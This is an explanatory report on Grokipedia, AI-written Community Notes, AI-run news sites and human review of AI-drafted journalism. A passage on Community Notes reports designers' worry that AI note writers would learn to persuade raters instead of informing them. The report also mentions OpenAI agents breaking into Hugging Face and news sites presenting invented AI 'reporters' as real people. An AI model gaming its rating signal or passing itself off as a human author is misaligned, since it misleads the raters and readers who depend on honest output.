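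Studies disagree about whether Grokipedia relies on academic sources more than Wikipedia does. *What did Elon change?* found that it does. *Epistemic Substitution* (2025) found the opposite in 1,000 matched pairs of heavily revised articles, and again in September 2026 in 200 articles on subjects that Wikipedia's editors consider essential. In the second set, academic sources made up a smaller share of Grokipedia's citations in 88 per cent of the pairs, and Grokipedia cited fewer sources per 1,000 words. The choice of samples may explain the disagreement, since Wikipedia's volunteers have spent years improving the sources of its most important articles and much less time on obscure ones.

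On controversial subjects the difference is larger. DiResta's *Source Wars and Bespoke Realities* cites an analysis by Alexios Mantzarlis of the publication Indicator, which found that 85 per cent of Grokipedia's articles on such subjects cited at least one source that Wikipedia's editors consider generally unreliable, compared with 53 per cent on Wikipedia. Nearly 22 per cent cited a source that Wikipedia has blacklisted, compared with 2 per cent on Wikipedia. Musk doesn't accept Wikipedia's judgement of sources, and longer articles with more citations have more chances to include a bad one, but length alone is unlikely to explain an elevenfold difference in the use of blacklisted sources.

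Grokipedia's political slant is less simple than its critics or Musk suggest. *Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Posztos, 2026) compared the two sites' biographies of 1,614 Democratic and Republican politicians in February and November 2026. For nine in ten Republicans, Grokipedia's version read as if a more conservative author had written it. For Democrats this was true only about half the time. Among the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, biographies of more conservative politicians read as if more conservative authors had written them on both sites, but the effect was about twice as strong on Grokipedia. So Grokipedia's biographies of the most liberal politicians read as further left than the other site's, and those of the most conservative read as further right. Republicans in races where Musk's political action committee had spent money got no extra help.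 An order from the owner to favour Republicans would probably not produce this pattern, and perhaps nobody at the company can readily explain it.

The evidence on accuracy is thinner. In *Elon Musk's Grokipedia is littered with mistakes*, Bill Adair (2026), who founded the fact-checking site PolitiFact, found 32 errors in Grokipedia's 5,600-word article about him, or one every 175 words. Only seven were details Grok seemed to have made up. Wikipedia's article on him has 700 words and no errors. A second Grokipedia article merges him with a baseball player of the same name who died in 2002. The error rate may not hold for other articles, since this is one man's biography, though few people could check it as well as he could. Adair also credits Grokipedia with finding details in remote corners of the internet and adding context that Wikipedia often lacks. His Wikipedia article dwells on trivial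 events and contains no criticism of his work.

### Who reads it

Grokipedia now has more than 6 million articles. DiResta and Robertson cite an estimate of 6.7 million visits in June 2026, which made it about the 11,000th most visited website. Grokipedia's own counter shows over 83 million views of its Barack Obama article since launch. That is more than the whole site would get in a year at the June rate, so the counter probably includes a lot of automated traffic.

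Grokipedia also reaches people who never visit it. An analysis from March 2026 found about 356,000 citations of Grokipedia in answers from ChatGPT, Google's AI products and other AI systems, compared with about 25 million citations of Wikipedia. Still, a chatbot could repeat a false Grokipedia biography to the person's prospective employer.

### Getting a correction

The procedure can appeal to the person concerned. In January 2026 the video creator Nuseir Yassin found a 10,000-word Grokipedia article about his career. He called it 95 per cent accurate, though it said he was divorced when he had never married. In a post quoted in IBTimes UK's *Can Elon Musk's Grokipedia Beat Wikipedia?*, he marvelled at the site's design and contrasted it with "begging an anonymous editor" for a correction. A decision within minutes is an advantage for someone with a simple error to fix and a good source.

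An invented event is harder to correct on Grokipedia than a wrong detail about a real one. *Fixing Grokipedia's Fake News* (Savage, 2026) describes an attempt to delete an invented event that came with nonexistent articles about it. Grok refused because the request lacked corroboration from several independent references. That rule is reasonable for most edits. If Grok had misdated the attack on Pearl Harbor, for example, a reader could cite any history book. But the rule also makes readers disprove claims they did not make, and no reference work states that an imaginary event did not occur.

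Then the procedure for reviewing suggested edits stopped working. DiResta and Robertson examined 34,519 articles with 225,496 suggested edits and found no decision after late April 2026. They submitted a simple edit saying that SpaceX had gone public in June, and it stayed "in review", as did other people's requests to add the same fact. By August, 13,002 suggestions were waiting. They also compared archived copies of about 480 articles from before and after 24 April and found that none had changed. The company made no announcement. Thirteen volunteers had submitted more than two-fifths of all the suggestions made by people. One of them wrote that a member of the company's staff had acknowledged his complaint but couldn't tell him anything.

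The log is also an unreliable record of what Grok decided. After an apparent mass rewrite of the articles in March, many suggestions that Grok had accepted were listed as rejected, because the software could no longer find the passages they referred to. Nine of ten early corrections to the article on the actress Prunella Scales now appear as rejected, although the article seems to contain them.

Updates resumed in late September, so for roughly five months a person whom Grokipedia described wrongly had no working procedure for getting the error corrected. Mynet's *Grokipedia aylar sonra yeniden harekete geçti* ("Grokipedia active again after months") reports that Grok accepted a test edit adding a video game's release date, while the sources for the article on Honolulu had gone unchecked for about seven months.

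### Wikipedia's history pages and its rule on AI text

Wikipedia makes corrections more slowly but in public. Anyone can see every change to an article, which account made it and who reversed it. They can also read the editors' arguments on a discussion page and reopen an argument if they disagree with the outcome. Volunteers with extra powers deal with bad behaviour. This doesn't guarantee a fair biography. Adair has left his own alone because Wikipedia's conflict-of-interest policy, as he describes it, prohibits people from editing articles about themselves, so he has to hope that a stranger will edit it.

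DiResta and Robertson write that Wikipedia also blocks AI submissions. The rule keeps a person answerable for each edit, but it depends on other editors noticing when somebody breaks it. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) pointed out that some users have edited Wikipedia with generative AI, in good faith and bad, and will continue to do so. Adair says editors are still debating how and when to use AI, and thinks it could help an overworked community. Software that found missing facts and left the writing to an editor would preserve most of what makes Wikipedia accountable.

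### How a Community Note gets published

Community Notes began in 2021 with people doing all the work. Contributors write short notes with sources, and other contributors rate them as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. A simple majority would let the larger political camp control the notes, so X uses a scoring method that looks for agreement between people who usually disagree. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, give its core as a formula:

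predicted rating = overall mean + rater intercept + note intercept + (rater's viewpoint factor × note's viewpoint factor)

The overall mean is how favourably people rate notes in general. The rater intercept adjusts for people who are generous or strict with every note. The viewpoint factors, which the software infers from past ratings, measure how well a note suits one side, and in practice they largely follow the left–right divide. The note intercept is the support that the other terms can't explain. X uses it as the note's score and shows the note if the score is high enough.

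Suppose a post claims that the council has already closed a bus depot, and three notes try to correct it. A rating of "helpful" counts as 1 and "not helpful" as 0. In this example, the overall mean is 0.5, all rater intercepts are 0, and the viewpoint factor is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for those on the right.

| | Note A | Note B | Note C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters on the left who find it helpful | 10 of 10 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
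| Raters on the right who find it helpful | 0 of 2 | 4 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Share of all raters | 83% | 67% | 100% |
| Note's viewpoint factor | −0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Note intercept (score) | **0** | **0.17** | **0.5** |

Note A has more support than Note B but a lower score. Note A's viewpoint factor explains its ratings completely, so the formula gives 0.5 + 0 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 for raters on the left and 0.5 + 0 + (1 × −0.5) = 0 for those on the right. Another hundred supporters on the left wouldn't change this. The viewpoint factor cannot explain why both sides like Note B, so the intercept has to account for it. The real system estimates all these numbers together from millions of ratings, and it pulls the scores of notes with few ratings towards zero. In effect, a note needs at least ten ratings to appear.

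### AI programs as note writers

X announced in July 2025 that it would let AI programs write notes, with labels and separate accounts. It promised "Humans still in charge", which Indicator described as protesting too much. The first program began operating on 2 September.

*Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), a paper by X's staff, describes the rules for programs that write notes. A new program first writes 50 test notes. At least 95 per cent must have working links, and software checks the notes for abuse and for whether they address the post without adding opinion. After that, the number of notes the program may submit depends on its hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, divided by all its recent notes. A hit rate of 10 per cent allows 50 notes a day, and 20 per cent allows the maximum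 of 500. Under these rules, a program that did no better than the average human writer could submit about five a day.

The AI share grew faster than outsiders expected.

| Period | Who measured | AI notes as a share of the notes shown |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 to March 2026 | R Street, a think tank | 13.9%, from 24 active accounts |
| First three weeks of May 2026 | Indicator | 50.3%, from eight accounts |
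| 2 to 29 June 2026 | X's staff | 52%, from X's own program alone |

R Street's *AI Writers on Community Notes* predicted that AI might write 10 to 20 per cent of notes by mid-2026. In June, X's own program, the Community Writer, wrote 41 per cent. Indicator had described a tiny group of hobbyists and researchers gaining power over the notes, but X itself is now the largest author. Miller and colleagues say that X's program gets no special access and has the same quotas as other people's programs, and X has published the program's code.

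More corrections reach users now that AI programs write notes. X showed 86 per cent more notes a day in September 2026 than just before the first AI writer started. In June, 42 per cent of the posts with a published note had notes only from AI programs, and AI programs had proposed no note for another 30 per cent. People still contribute a good deal, especially on fast-moving subjects.

People decide which notes appear, but software limits which notes they can choose from. The Community Writer predicts which posts could earn a successful note, drafts notes with two versions of Grok, and discards those it predicts raters will dislike. From the largest list of posts, it drafted notes for 76,787 posts in June and submitted notes for only 8,981. It checks the ratings on its submitted notes every minute and can delete a note after as few as three ratings if it predicts with high confidence that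 the note will fail. This saves volunteers' time, but it sometimes replaces their decision with a prediction of it.

### Whether the AI notes are better

R Street found that 18.0 per cent of AI-written notes reached the public, compared with 8.9 per cent of human-written ones. But AI programs, unlike people, can write only about posts that users have already flagged, so the two groups were not doing the same task.

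*AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) reports a field experiment that gives a fairer comparison. Li and Bakker built their own AI writer and ran it on X from November 2025 to January 2026. They used 108,169 ratings to compare its 1,614 published notes with 1,332 human notes on the same posts. On average, raters on the left, right and centre all preferred the AI notes. The advantage was about ten percentage points in the centre and shrank towards the extremes, faster on the right.

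Even so, X published only 13 per cent of these AI notes and 18 per cent of the human ones. The AI writer had to wait until enough users had flagged a post, so its notes usually came later and collected fewer ratings. Li and Bakker therefore reran the scoring using only raters who had rated every note on a post. The AI notes then scored 0.21 on average and the human notes 0.18, a small but statistically significant difference. They could do this because X publishes both the ratings and the scoring code, but nobody outside the company can rerun its feed in the same way.

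AI writers have a clear weakness in judging whether a post needs a note. R Street reports that when raters called an AI note unhelpful, about half said the post hadn't needed one. One program accurately traced the origin of a character in a meme but failed to recognize that the post was a joke.

### What the designers feared

Li and colleagues, who included X staff, set out their worries in June 2025, before any AI program had written a note.

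They feared that AI programs would produce more notes than volunteers could rate, and suggested guiding raters to the most important posts, grouping nearly identical notes, and reusing approved notes when a claim recurred. X's quotas and early deletions address the same problem, and the Community Writer's notes received only 22 per cent of all ratings in June. Yet 54 per cent of the notes without a verdict had fewer than ten ratings, too few to be published however good they were. R Street recommends sending raters first to writers with a strong record. That would get more corrections published but would also favour X's own program over newcomers.

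Human writers might lose interest as AI programs write more notes. Early evidence is reassuring, since R Street found that people kept writing roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month through March 2026. But AI programs wrote only about an eighth of the notes then, and the harder test came later. Li and colleagues proposed AI tools to help people research and draft notes. *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes* (2026) describes Collaborative Notes, which X introduced in February 2026. Grok writes a draft, and contributors rate it and suggest changes.

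A third worry was that a model learning to please everyone might settle on one bland style, so Li and colleagues would also reward notes that try something new.

Li and colleagues worried most that AI writers would learn to persuade raters instead of informing them. The scoring method rewards notes that people with different views find helpful, but those people can all believe the same well-written falsehood. One proposed safeguard is to have two AI systems argue in front of the rater, one attacking the note and the other defending it. The Community Writer instead uses a filter that compares screenshots of the post and of the cited sources. But X trained one of its two Grok versions on what people had found helpful, the signal they warned a model might learn to exploit. The comparisons by R Street, Li and Bakker, and X's staff also rely on ratings, so they cannot separate true notes from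 false ones that convinced both sides.

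## News sites run by AI agents

On some news sites, AI agents find a story, write the whole article and check it, and sometimes they publish it before any person has read it. They do more than the AI programs that write Community Notes, which produce a few sentences and wait for volunteers to rate them. J·Index, a database of AI projects in journalism, lists only about 30 outlets built around such agents, according to Vzglyad's *Автономные ИИ-редакции вышли на рынок новостей* (2026) ("Autonomous AI newsrooms have entered the news market"). In La Nación's interview *Katya Gorchinskaya*, the Ukrainian journalist who created the database says the news industry as a whole is still at an early stage with AI. One person owns several of the best-known sites, which ought to make it easy to say who answers for an article.

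### How RuntimeWire makes an article

Ryan Merket, a technology investor in Austin, Texas, launched RuntimeWire in May 2026 to cover start-ups and AI. In *Tehisintellekt tungib ajakirjanike marjamaale* ("AI invades the journalists' patch"), Port compares it to a professional news production line that lacks only journalists. An article goes through roughly these steps.

1. Agents watch web forums, podcasts, company reports, court files and other sources, and pick out what looks new. Merket also feeds in things he has spotted himself.
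2. The system researches the background and looks for primary sources.
3. It drafts, edits and fact-checks the article.
4. It estimates the risk of publishing. If it finds none, it publishes the article by itself. Otherwise it asks Merket.

Merket wrote the rules for these steps. Arab48's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026) ("AI enters the newsrooms") reports that he decides which subjects have priority, what counts as verified, and when the evidence is too weak to publish.

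Merket also makes many of the individual editorial decisions. Salkever, a former technology editor at *BusinessWeek*, reports that, by RuntimeWire's own figures, about half the stories begin with something Merket noticed, and that in a recent month Merket made the final decision to publish on roughly six in ten, while the rest went out under his rules.

The site published 1,627 articles in its first 11 weeks, or about 21 a day. Ingram reports in *A replay of the "are bloggers journalists?" debate but with AI* that these were only 2.3 per cent of the 71,796 stories written in that time. If Merket approved six in ten throughout, he approved about 13 a day, and around 650 articles appeared without his approval. He says he works 14 to 16 hours a day, which is enough time to review 13 articles, so his approval can be a real check, though it probably isn't always a thorough one. Merket told *Wired*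 that he once ran the site by text message from a campsite in a national park, and that it published more than 80 articles that week.

RuntimeWire's ethics page, quoted in Gizmodo's *An AI-Powered News Site Scooped Human Journalists. Now What?*, says that "the pipeline starts and ends with people". Merket told journalists by email that a human editor makes the final call. Most readers would take this to mean that somebody had read the article, but for four articles in ten it is true only if writing the rules in advance counts as making the final call.

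### Six minutes at Black Hat

RuntimeWire became widely known in August 2026. Merket saw a photo on X that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had posted from Black Hat, a security conference in Las Vegas. The photo included a code linking to the live captions of a talk in which OpenAI staff described how the company's AI agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Merket captured the transcript and gave it to his system, which checked the speakers' identities against official documents and compared their account with records of earlier incidents. He then decided to publish, and the article appeared about six minutes after he had given the system the transcript. *Wired*, which had reporters at the conference, published more than three hours later.

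This case, often cited as proof that AI newsrooms can beat human ones, does show that they can be faster. But people spotted the lead and approved the article, so we can learn little from it about articles that nobody approves. In La Nación's interview *Ryan Merket*, Merket likewise credits the tools with the reach and human judgement with the story. He also says he would rather publish second with proof than first with a rumour.

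Reviewers disagreed about the article. Ingram, who has covered technology for many years, found it clear and well written and could not have told that AI agents wrote nearly all of it. Gizmodo found it flat, a play-by-play without the insight or investigative depth of good human reporting. Both descriptions could fit an article based on the transcript of a public talk, since the agents didn't have to persuade anyone to give them information.

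RuntimeWire dug deeper for another scoop, finding signs in Anthropic's desktop app of an unannounced meeting recorder called Project Parka. It documented which versions of the software it had examined and which of its tests had failed. It also published cryptographic hashes, short codes computed from each file, so that other investigators can confirm they have identical files. Few newspapers give readers as much to check. Yet the site labels the article as Merket's original reporting and, as Salkever points out, does not disclose which parts of the work agents did.

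### What Merket's byline means

Most RuntimeWire articles carry Merket's name. A byline normally identifies the person who wrote an article, but here it identifies the person who takes responsibility for its accuracy. This is useful because anyone with a complaint knows whom to write to, and Merket can't excuse an error by saying the system surprised him, since he chose to let it publish. But the byline can also mislead readers, who will assume that he wrote the article or at least read it.

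Merket publishes the site's operating statistics, and Ingram credits him with publicising his misses as well as his scoops. Google and Apple volunteered less about the mistakes in their summaries. But Merket himself decides what counts as a miss. If the night editor of the regional newspaper refuses to correct a false story, the complainant can appeal to the editor-in-chief. Merket has no boss, so an unsatisfied complainant has to go public or go to court.

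Readers may not catch many errors either. By Merket's figures, the site had 205,000 article views in 11 weeks, or about 126 per article. He says some articles get almost no traffic, while popular ones reach tens of thousands of readers. Readers will soon complain about an error in a popular article, but an error in an article with a dozen readers may still be there when a chatbot retrieves the article.

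The site costs about $100 a day to run, not counting Merket's time. Nicholas Diakopoulos, who studies computational journalism at Northwestern University, told *Wired* he wasn't sure that AI-written news sites would find much of an audience. Ingram thinks they will wherever a few minutes' lead can move a share price. A site this cheap can keep running with few readers, so there could be a great many such sites even if Diakopoulos's doubts prove correct.

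### The other outlets in the Reuters Institute report

The Reuters Institute's *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents* (2026) describes RuntimeWire and four other outlets across the US, Canada, Croatia and Italy, drawing on interviews with the people who run them. The other four give AI very different amounts of authority.

Of these sites, Redazione Zero, in Italy, gives AI the most control. Every morning two agents, one using a model from Anthropic and one using a model from OpenAI, gather news independently. The system selects stories and writes them up under a published editorial charter, and separate models check the facts and block articles they flag as doubtful. Another agent then writes an editorial explaining the day's choices. The site's publisher, the software developer Emilio Salmeri, does not read the articles or the editorial before they are published.

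Salmeri's rules bar the system from covering crime or the courts and from giving medical advice, where an error would do the most damage. It normally needs two independent sources for each story. The site promises readers who object to an article an answer within 48 hours, and Salmeri alone decides whether to correct it, withdraw it or reject the objection. In his view, the system has no authority to rule on its own mistakes. Grokipedia, by contrast, lets Grok rule on corrections to articles Grok wrote. Under Salmeri's arrangement, complaints at least reach a person who can be embarrassed by them, though he is judging complaints about a system he built.

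Moj Kraj ("My Area"), in Croatia, is the best example in favor of automation. It covers more than 124 towns using over 2,000 sources, including council and utility company websites and traffic and weather notices. Its founder, the software engineer Tihomir Jauk, says that traditional media don't always have time to follow such small sources. The system writes about 100 drafts a day and publishes the 20 to 30 that pass automatic tests of accuracy, language, tone and neutrality. A plan to close a bus depot might first appear on a council website that no journalist reads, and passengers in a small town would be better off with a dull machine-written item about it than with nothing. However, an item can pass the tests and still lack information that the council left out. If the council's notice calls the closure a "consolidation of services", a neutral and accurate summary will probably use the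 same phrase.

People do more of the work at the other two outlets. Nicholas De Leon, a veteran technology journalist, runs the *Tucson Daily Brief* in Arizona. AI produces minutes of local council meetings, a two-minute podcast in a cloned version of his voice and a Spanish-language TikTok channel with a virtual presenter, but De Leon edits every high-stakes story himself. In Canada, an entrepreneur revived the bankrupt *Journal Métro* with one human editor. AI drafts the routine news so that the editor can spend his time on complicated local stories. This is closer to the practice of established publishers such as Mediahuis. Tobitt's *Mediahuis trials use of AI agents to carry out ‘first-line’ news reporting* reports that a person checks every article in the publisher's trial before it goes out.

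### World Pulse Now

World Pulse Now groups other outlets' articles into continuing stories and gives each story a headline, a summary and a rank. *Autonomous Editorial Systems and Computational Investigation with Artificial Intelligence* (Banafea, 2026) describes the system from its builder's perspective. People set its goals, limits and operating parameters but do not choose any headline, summary or ranking when it publishes.

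When an article arrives, language models extract its claims, sources and dates, and the system turns the text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It compares these with the stories it already has. If the article matches a story, the system adds it and updates the story. If not, the system holds the article until enough similar reports arrive to open a new story, then attaches the earlier ones. In Banafea's example, 12 articles (13 by the paper's daily counts) from seven news organisations became one story between 18 and 20 January 2026. The example shows that the grouping works in one case, but it doesn't test whether the summary was accurate or the story deserved its rank.

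The system is meant to judge how important a story is. Unlike X's feed, it does not rank stories by predicting what a user will do with them. People can ask Banafea to defend the method, and an engineer should be able to trace how an article ended up where it did, because each model has a fixed job in a controlled sequence.

The method gives more weight to details that recur across sources than to details that appear in only one, an editorial policy that not every editor would accept. Suppose six websites copy the council's announcement that it will "move" the bus depot, and one reporter has obtained a document showing that the depot will close. The reporter's discovery is the news, but the system would give more weight to the announcement. Banafea writes that agreement counts for more when sources are independent, but does not explain how the system detects six copies of one press release.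 The paper also does not describe any way for the reporter to object.

### Aria Bloom and other invented reporters

Redazione Zero and World Pulse Now leave individual decisions to machines, but readers can find out who runs the sites. "Dr." Aria Bloom is an invented AI reporter whose byline has no named person behind it. *Who answers for an AI journalist?* (Tameez, 2026) quotes Alberto Puliafito's account of the persona in the media publication The Fix. Bloom is no longer presented as having a doctorate and is now called an "AI Research Agent", but still appears in a synthetic lab coat. Puliafito expects this to continue until regulators work out who must answer for such reporters.

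The new title no longer misleads readers into thinking that a scientist wrote the article, but it doesn't help a person whom the article describes falsely. We News, a site that rewrites news for more than 100 Canadian cities, has the same problem. It clearly labels its reporters, including a grey-haired editor-in-chief called "Gordon Halloway", as AI-generated. Global News' *AI ‘journalists’ start to appear in Canada* reports that when The Canadian Press, some of whose reporting the site had reused, tried to reach a human there, the chat returned error messages and emails to the contact address bounced.

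Finding the operator of an unlabelled site can take an investigation. WLRN's *The rise and fall of an AI-driven ‘local news outlet’* (2026) reports that the editor-in-chief and reporters listed by the South Florida Standard did not exist. AI had generated their photographs and biographies, including that of the editor, Sofia Delgado, described as a bilingual mother of two from Hialeah. It had also rewritten articles taken from real news outlets. When journalists began asking questions, the people behind the site removed the biographies and then took the site offline. They said they hadn't intended to plagiarise.

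The journalists worked with a podcast team and a professor of journalism who examined the site's code. Traces in the code connected the Standard to more than a dozen similar sites and eventually to Drew Chapin, a technology executive in Philadelphia, according to The Florida Trib (2026). The Standard's web address now leads to the investigation that exposed it. The operator was eventually accountable, in that people questioned him and his site closed, but only because two news organisations spent time investigating a small fake newspaper, which most people with a complaint could not have done.

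A site can give its agents invented names without hiding who runs it. The Dissent, a site about San Francisco, also gives its agents names and personalities, such as the city hall reporter "Bex Connolly", but its owner, Dakota Carrasco, is publicly known. Ingram suggests that separate names make it easier to notice when one agent behaves differently from the rest. Decrypt, a cryptocurrency news site, uses the plain byline "Decrypt Agent", which appeared on 625 articles between March and 20 October 2026. In July the site laid off most of its editorial team. Named individuals had bylines on 80 per cent of its articles in June and 53 per cent in October, according to Press Gazette's *Bots are replacing reporters in cryptocurrency journalism*. Readers can see that a machine wrote the agent's articles and which company published them, but the company has fewer people left who could explain a mistake.

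### The Robo-Reporters experiment

Outsiders seldom see how such agents choose their sources. In *Robo-Reporters*, Kraishan, Jitkajornwanich and Kee (2026) tried to measure this. They built four agents with the same language model, Claude Sonnet 4, and the same tools for searching the web, reading pages and assessing sources. The agents differed only in how they organised the work.

Each agent attempted the same 50 tasks, ten at each of five levels: checking a claim, summarising an event, building a timeline, comparing sources, and investigating hidden connections such as conflicts of interest. All 200 runs took place in January 2026, without human intervention.

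| Design | How it works | Average accuracy | Average time | Sources cited per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team (CrewAI) | A researcher, a writer and an editor agent; the editor can demand revisions | 84.7% | 60 seconds | 2.5 |
| Chain (LangChain) | Five fixed stages, each passing its result to the next | 76.9% | 30 seconds | 3.0 |
| Single agent (Claude) | One model plans, searches and writes in a continuous process | 75.5% | 36 seconds | 4.2 |
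| Loop (AutoGPT) | Repeats and refines until it rates its own output as satisfactory | 70.6% | 35 seconds | 3.5 |

Kraishan and colleagues report that the differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, so the results don't settle whether a newsroom should buy the team. Their p-value was 0.066, which means that if the four designs were equally accurate, differences at least this large would occur by chance about seven times in 100. However, the averages and standard deviations printed in the paper give a p-value of about 0.02, below the usual threshold of 0.05. Until someone explains this discrepancy or repeats the experiment, the team's advantage in accuracy is only a reasonable guess. The evidence on time is much firmer and shows that the team took about twice as long as the fastest design.

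The clearest result is that the single agent rejected 71.7 per cent of the sources it consulted. On average, it consulted 15 sources per task, read about seven in full and cited just over four. It cited 64 per cent of the high-authority sources it consulted and 18 per cent of the personal blogs. The researchers could follow these choices because the single agent kept a full log. For the other three designs, they could count only the sources in the finished text, because the software packages that ran the agents handled the searching internally and did not record it.

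An article about the bus depot might omit the passengers' association because the agent never found its statement, in which case the search should be improved, or because the agent found the statement and discarded it, in which case someone should question the rule it followed. An editor using the team design could not tell which had happened, even though that design scored highest for accuracy. It also listed its sources at the end in 76 per cent of its outputs, against 2 per cent for the single agent, so it would look more open to a reader. Kraishan and colleagues call for ways to make these packages record their filtering, and a publisher could demand this from a supplier.

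Several features of the experiment limit what a publisher can conclude from it. Each agent did each task only once, and a language model can give different answers to the same question, so the results don't show how consistent any design is. Software scored the answers, partly by matching keywords and measuring how similar the text was to a reference answer. If the correct answer were "The council plans to close the depot", such a method could well score "The council has closed the depot" too highly, because the two sentences share most of their words. An accuracy of 75 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a quarter of the articles were false. No human expert judged the writing, and no task involved interviewing anyone. The model is also old by the standards of late 2026, and current ones would probably do better, but a newer model would not make an unrecorded search visible.

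### Who reads the log

In one respect, an agent whose actions are logged is easier to audit than a human editor. A night editor who ignored a statement from a passengers' association may not remember receiving it a month later. If she gives a reason for ignoring it, nobody can be sure it was her reason at the time. With a complete log, an auditor could check whether and when an agent opened the statement and what it cited instead, and could compare thousands of such choices to see whether the agent regularly ignored certain kinds of source.

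Such logs are better at recording what an agent did than why it did it. Kraishan and colleagues scored each output on how visible its reasoning was, from 0 (completely opaque) to 1 (fully transparent), and the best design averaged 0.28. The agents rarely explained particular decisions, and they openly admitted being unable to do something in at most 8 per cent of any design's outputs.

Some AI newsrooms use transparency as a selling point. AegeanWire (2026), a Turkish site about the travel trade, lets anyone watch an animation of its eight agents working and taking coffee breaks, and see what the site spends on language models. A fact-checking agent removes claims that it can't verify, and a human editor can pause the whole system. The Machine Herald doesn't let humans publish directly. Every article must pass through its verification system and carries a cryptographic record of its origin.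 The site presents this as a way to keep human bias out of the selection and framing of stories, but people still decided what the system would accept as verified. The cryptographic record can help to establish where an article came from and that nobody has altered it since, but not whether the article is fair.

None of this requires anyone to answer questions. A hotel owner whom AegeanWire described wrongly could watch the agents all day without learning whether anyone would correct the article. Salmeri's promise to reply within 48 hours would help her more, even without a log, though a log would let him give her a much better reply.

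RuntimeWire discarded more than 900 stories a day in its first 11 weeks, which is too many for anyone to review in full. But if the share of articles Merket approves has stayed at about six in ten, only eight or nine a day are published without his approval. He could read those the next morning, along with a random sample of the rejected stories. However, the site has one owner and no staff, so nobody else can make him do this.

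## Human approval before publication, in established newsrooms and at The Wire by Acutus

Established news organisations usually promise that a person checks AI-written text before publication, whereas about four in ten RuntimeWire articles appear without anyone's approval. The check gives the newsroom a last chance to stop a mistake and gives an unhappy reader somebody to complain to. But an editor can approve an article without reading it, and the approval looks the same as if they had read it.

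### Why a better machine gets a worse checker

Automation bias can lead an editor into two kinds of mistake. Suppose software drafts a report saying that the council has closed the bus depot, when it has only proposed closing it. The editor may let the sentence through because the draft is fluent and the last fifty were fine. Or the software's fact-checker may flag only a councillor's misspelt name, and the editor may correct it and approve the article, assuming that everything else is right because it wasn't flagged.

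The Reuters Institute's *From guidelines to architecture*, published in August 2026, cites experiments by Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School on a similar tendency, which they call cognitive surrender. In three studies with 1,372 participants, people adopted AI answers that the researchers had deliberately made wrong, and using the AI made them more confident even when it was wrong. Editors may do better than these participants because their job is to find errors, but they also work to deadlines.

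The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described a slower problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about people who supervise industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the system and take over when it fails. An operator who only watches gradually loses the skills she will need in an emergency. Bainbridge also cited research showing that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. Operators are therefore less practised and less attentive when failures are rare. And if a company installed the computer because it decides better than a person, it is odd to ask a person to judge its decisions. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems may need the greatest investment in training their operators.

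An editor has one advantage over the pilots of Air France Flight 447, who had about four minutes to work out what was wrong. She can leave a draft unpublished until she has phoned the council to check it. If she doesn't have time to phone, it is usually because someone gave her too many drafts to handle.

In a hypothetical example, an editor reads 1,000 drafts from a poor AI system and 1,000 from a good one. Her attention drops with the good system because she seldom finds errors, and this affects the value of her approval.

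| | Poor machine | Good machine |
|---|---|---|
| Drafts with a serious error | 200 | 10 |
| Share of these she catches | 80% | 40% |
| Errors she stops | 160 | 4 |
| Errors that reach readers | 40 | 6 |

Readers are much better off with the more accurate machine, even though its checker is barely paying attention, so the irony is not an argument for worse software. But her approval stops only four errors in the second case, compared with 160 in the first, and she is still accountable for the six that get through. If she handles 40 drafts a day, she gets a draft with a serious error about once every two and a half days, and the remaining errors may well be the hardest to see.

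### The person at the end of Mediahuis's chain

Mediahuis, the Belgian publisher of about 25 titles including *De Standaard* and the *Irish Independent*, is testing AI agents to see how much of its routine news they can produce. Tobitt describes the plan, which Mediahuis's head of AI strategy, Ana Jakimovska, presented in February 2026.

1. Mediahuis collects material from parliaments, news agencies, companies, think tanks and politicians' social media accounts in a large database.
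2. Commissioning agents, which have information about each title, decide which stories would be relevant to its readers and have what Jakimovska called public value.
3. One agent writes the story and another finds pictures.
4. Further agents edit it and check it for legal problems and factual errors, and the fact-checking agent flags anything worrying.
5. A person reviews the story and publishes it.

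Another agent follows the public debate around a story. If opinions become polarised, it sends an editor the outline of a possible opinion piece.

Jakimovska wants to free more of the group's 2,000 journalists for what she calls signature journalism, which means knocking on doors and interviewing people. None of the agents in the chain can do that, and it is probably a better use of a reporter's day than rewriting agency copy. The arrangement also requires a person to approve every article before publication, which Redazione Zero and Moj Kraj do not.

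That person, however, sees a story only after it has been written. She can refuse a story about the bus depot, but if the commissioning agents decide it isn't worth writing, she never sees it. If the passengers' association isn't in the database, nothing in the finished article will show that its comment is missing. Jakimovska's examples of sources include a consumer organisation and Oxfam, so Mediahuis isn't limiting the database to official voices. Still, whoever chooses the sources affects thousands of future articles, and the reviewer sees only the results of that choice.

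Jakimovska called the early results very encouraging but gave no figures. The most informative figure would be how often the reviewer changes or rejects a story, and why. Bainbridge's point about practice also applies here. Reporters learn to notice what a council's announcement leaves out by writing dozens of dull articles about such announcements. If agents write those articles, Mediahuis will have to find another way to train the people who check them.

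### What editors say about the load

The Reuters Institute interviewed 20 newsroom leaders, experts and academics in 13 countries for its August article. Almost every newsroom regarded human oversight as its main safeguard, but several interviewees said that oversight was under strain.

Sannuta Raghu, who heads AI products at the Indian news site Scroll, said staff now closely check text they would once have been comfortable publishing, simply because AI was involved. This tires them, so Scroll limits how much AI-assisted output it expects them to review. This is one of the few measures in the interviews that directly addresses the time reviewers spend checking. Annika Ruoranen, formerly responsible for AI at the Finnish broadcaster YLE, worried about the middle managers who were already responsible for the quality of stories each day and then had to oversee AI as well.

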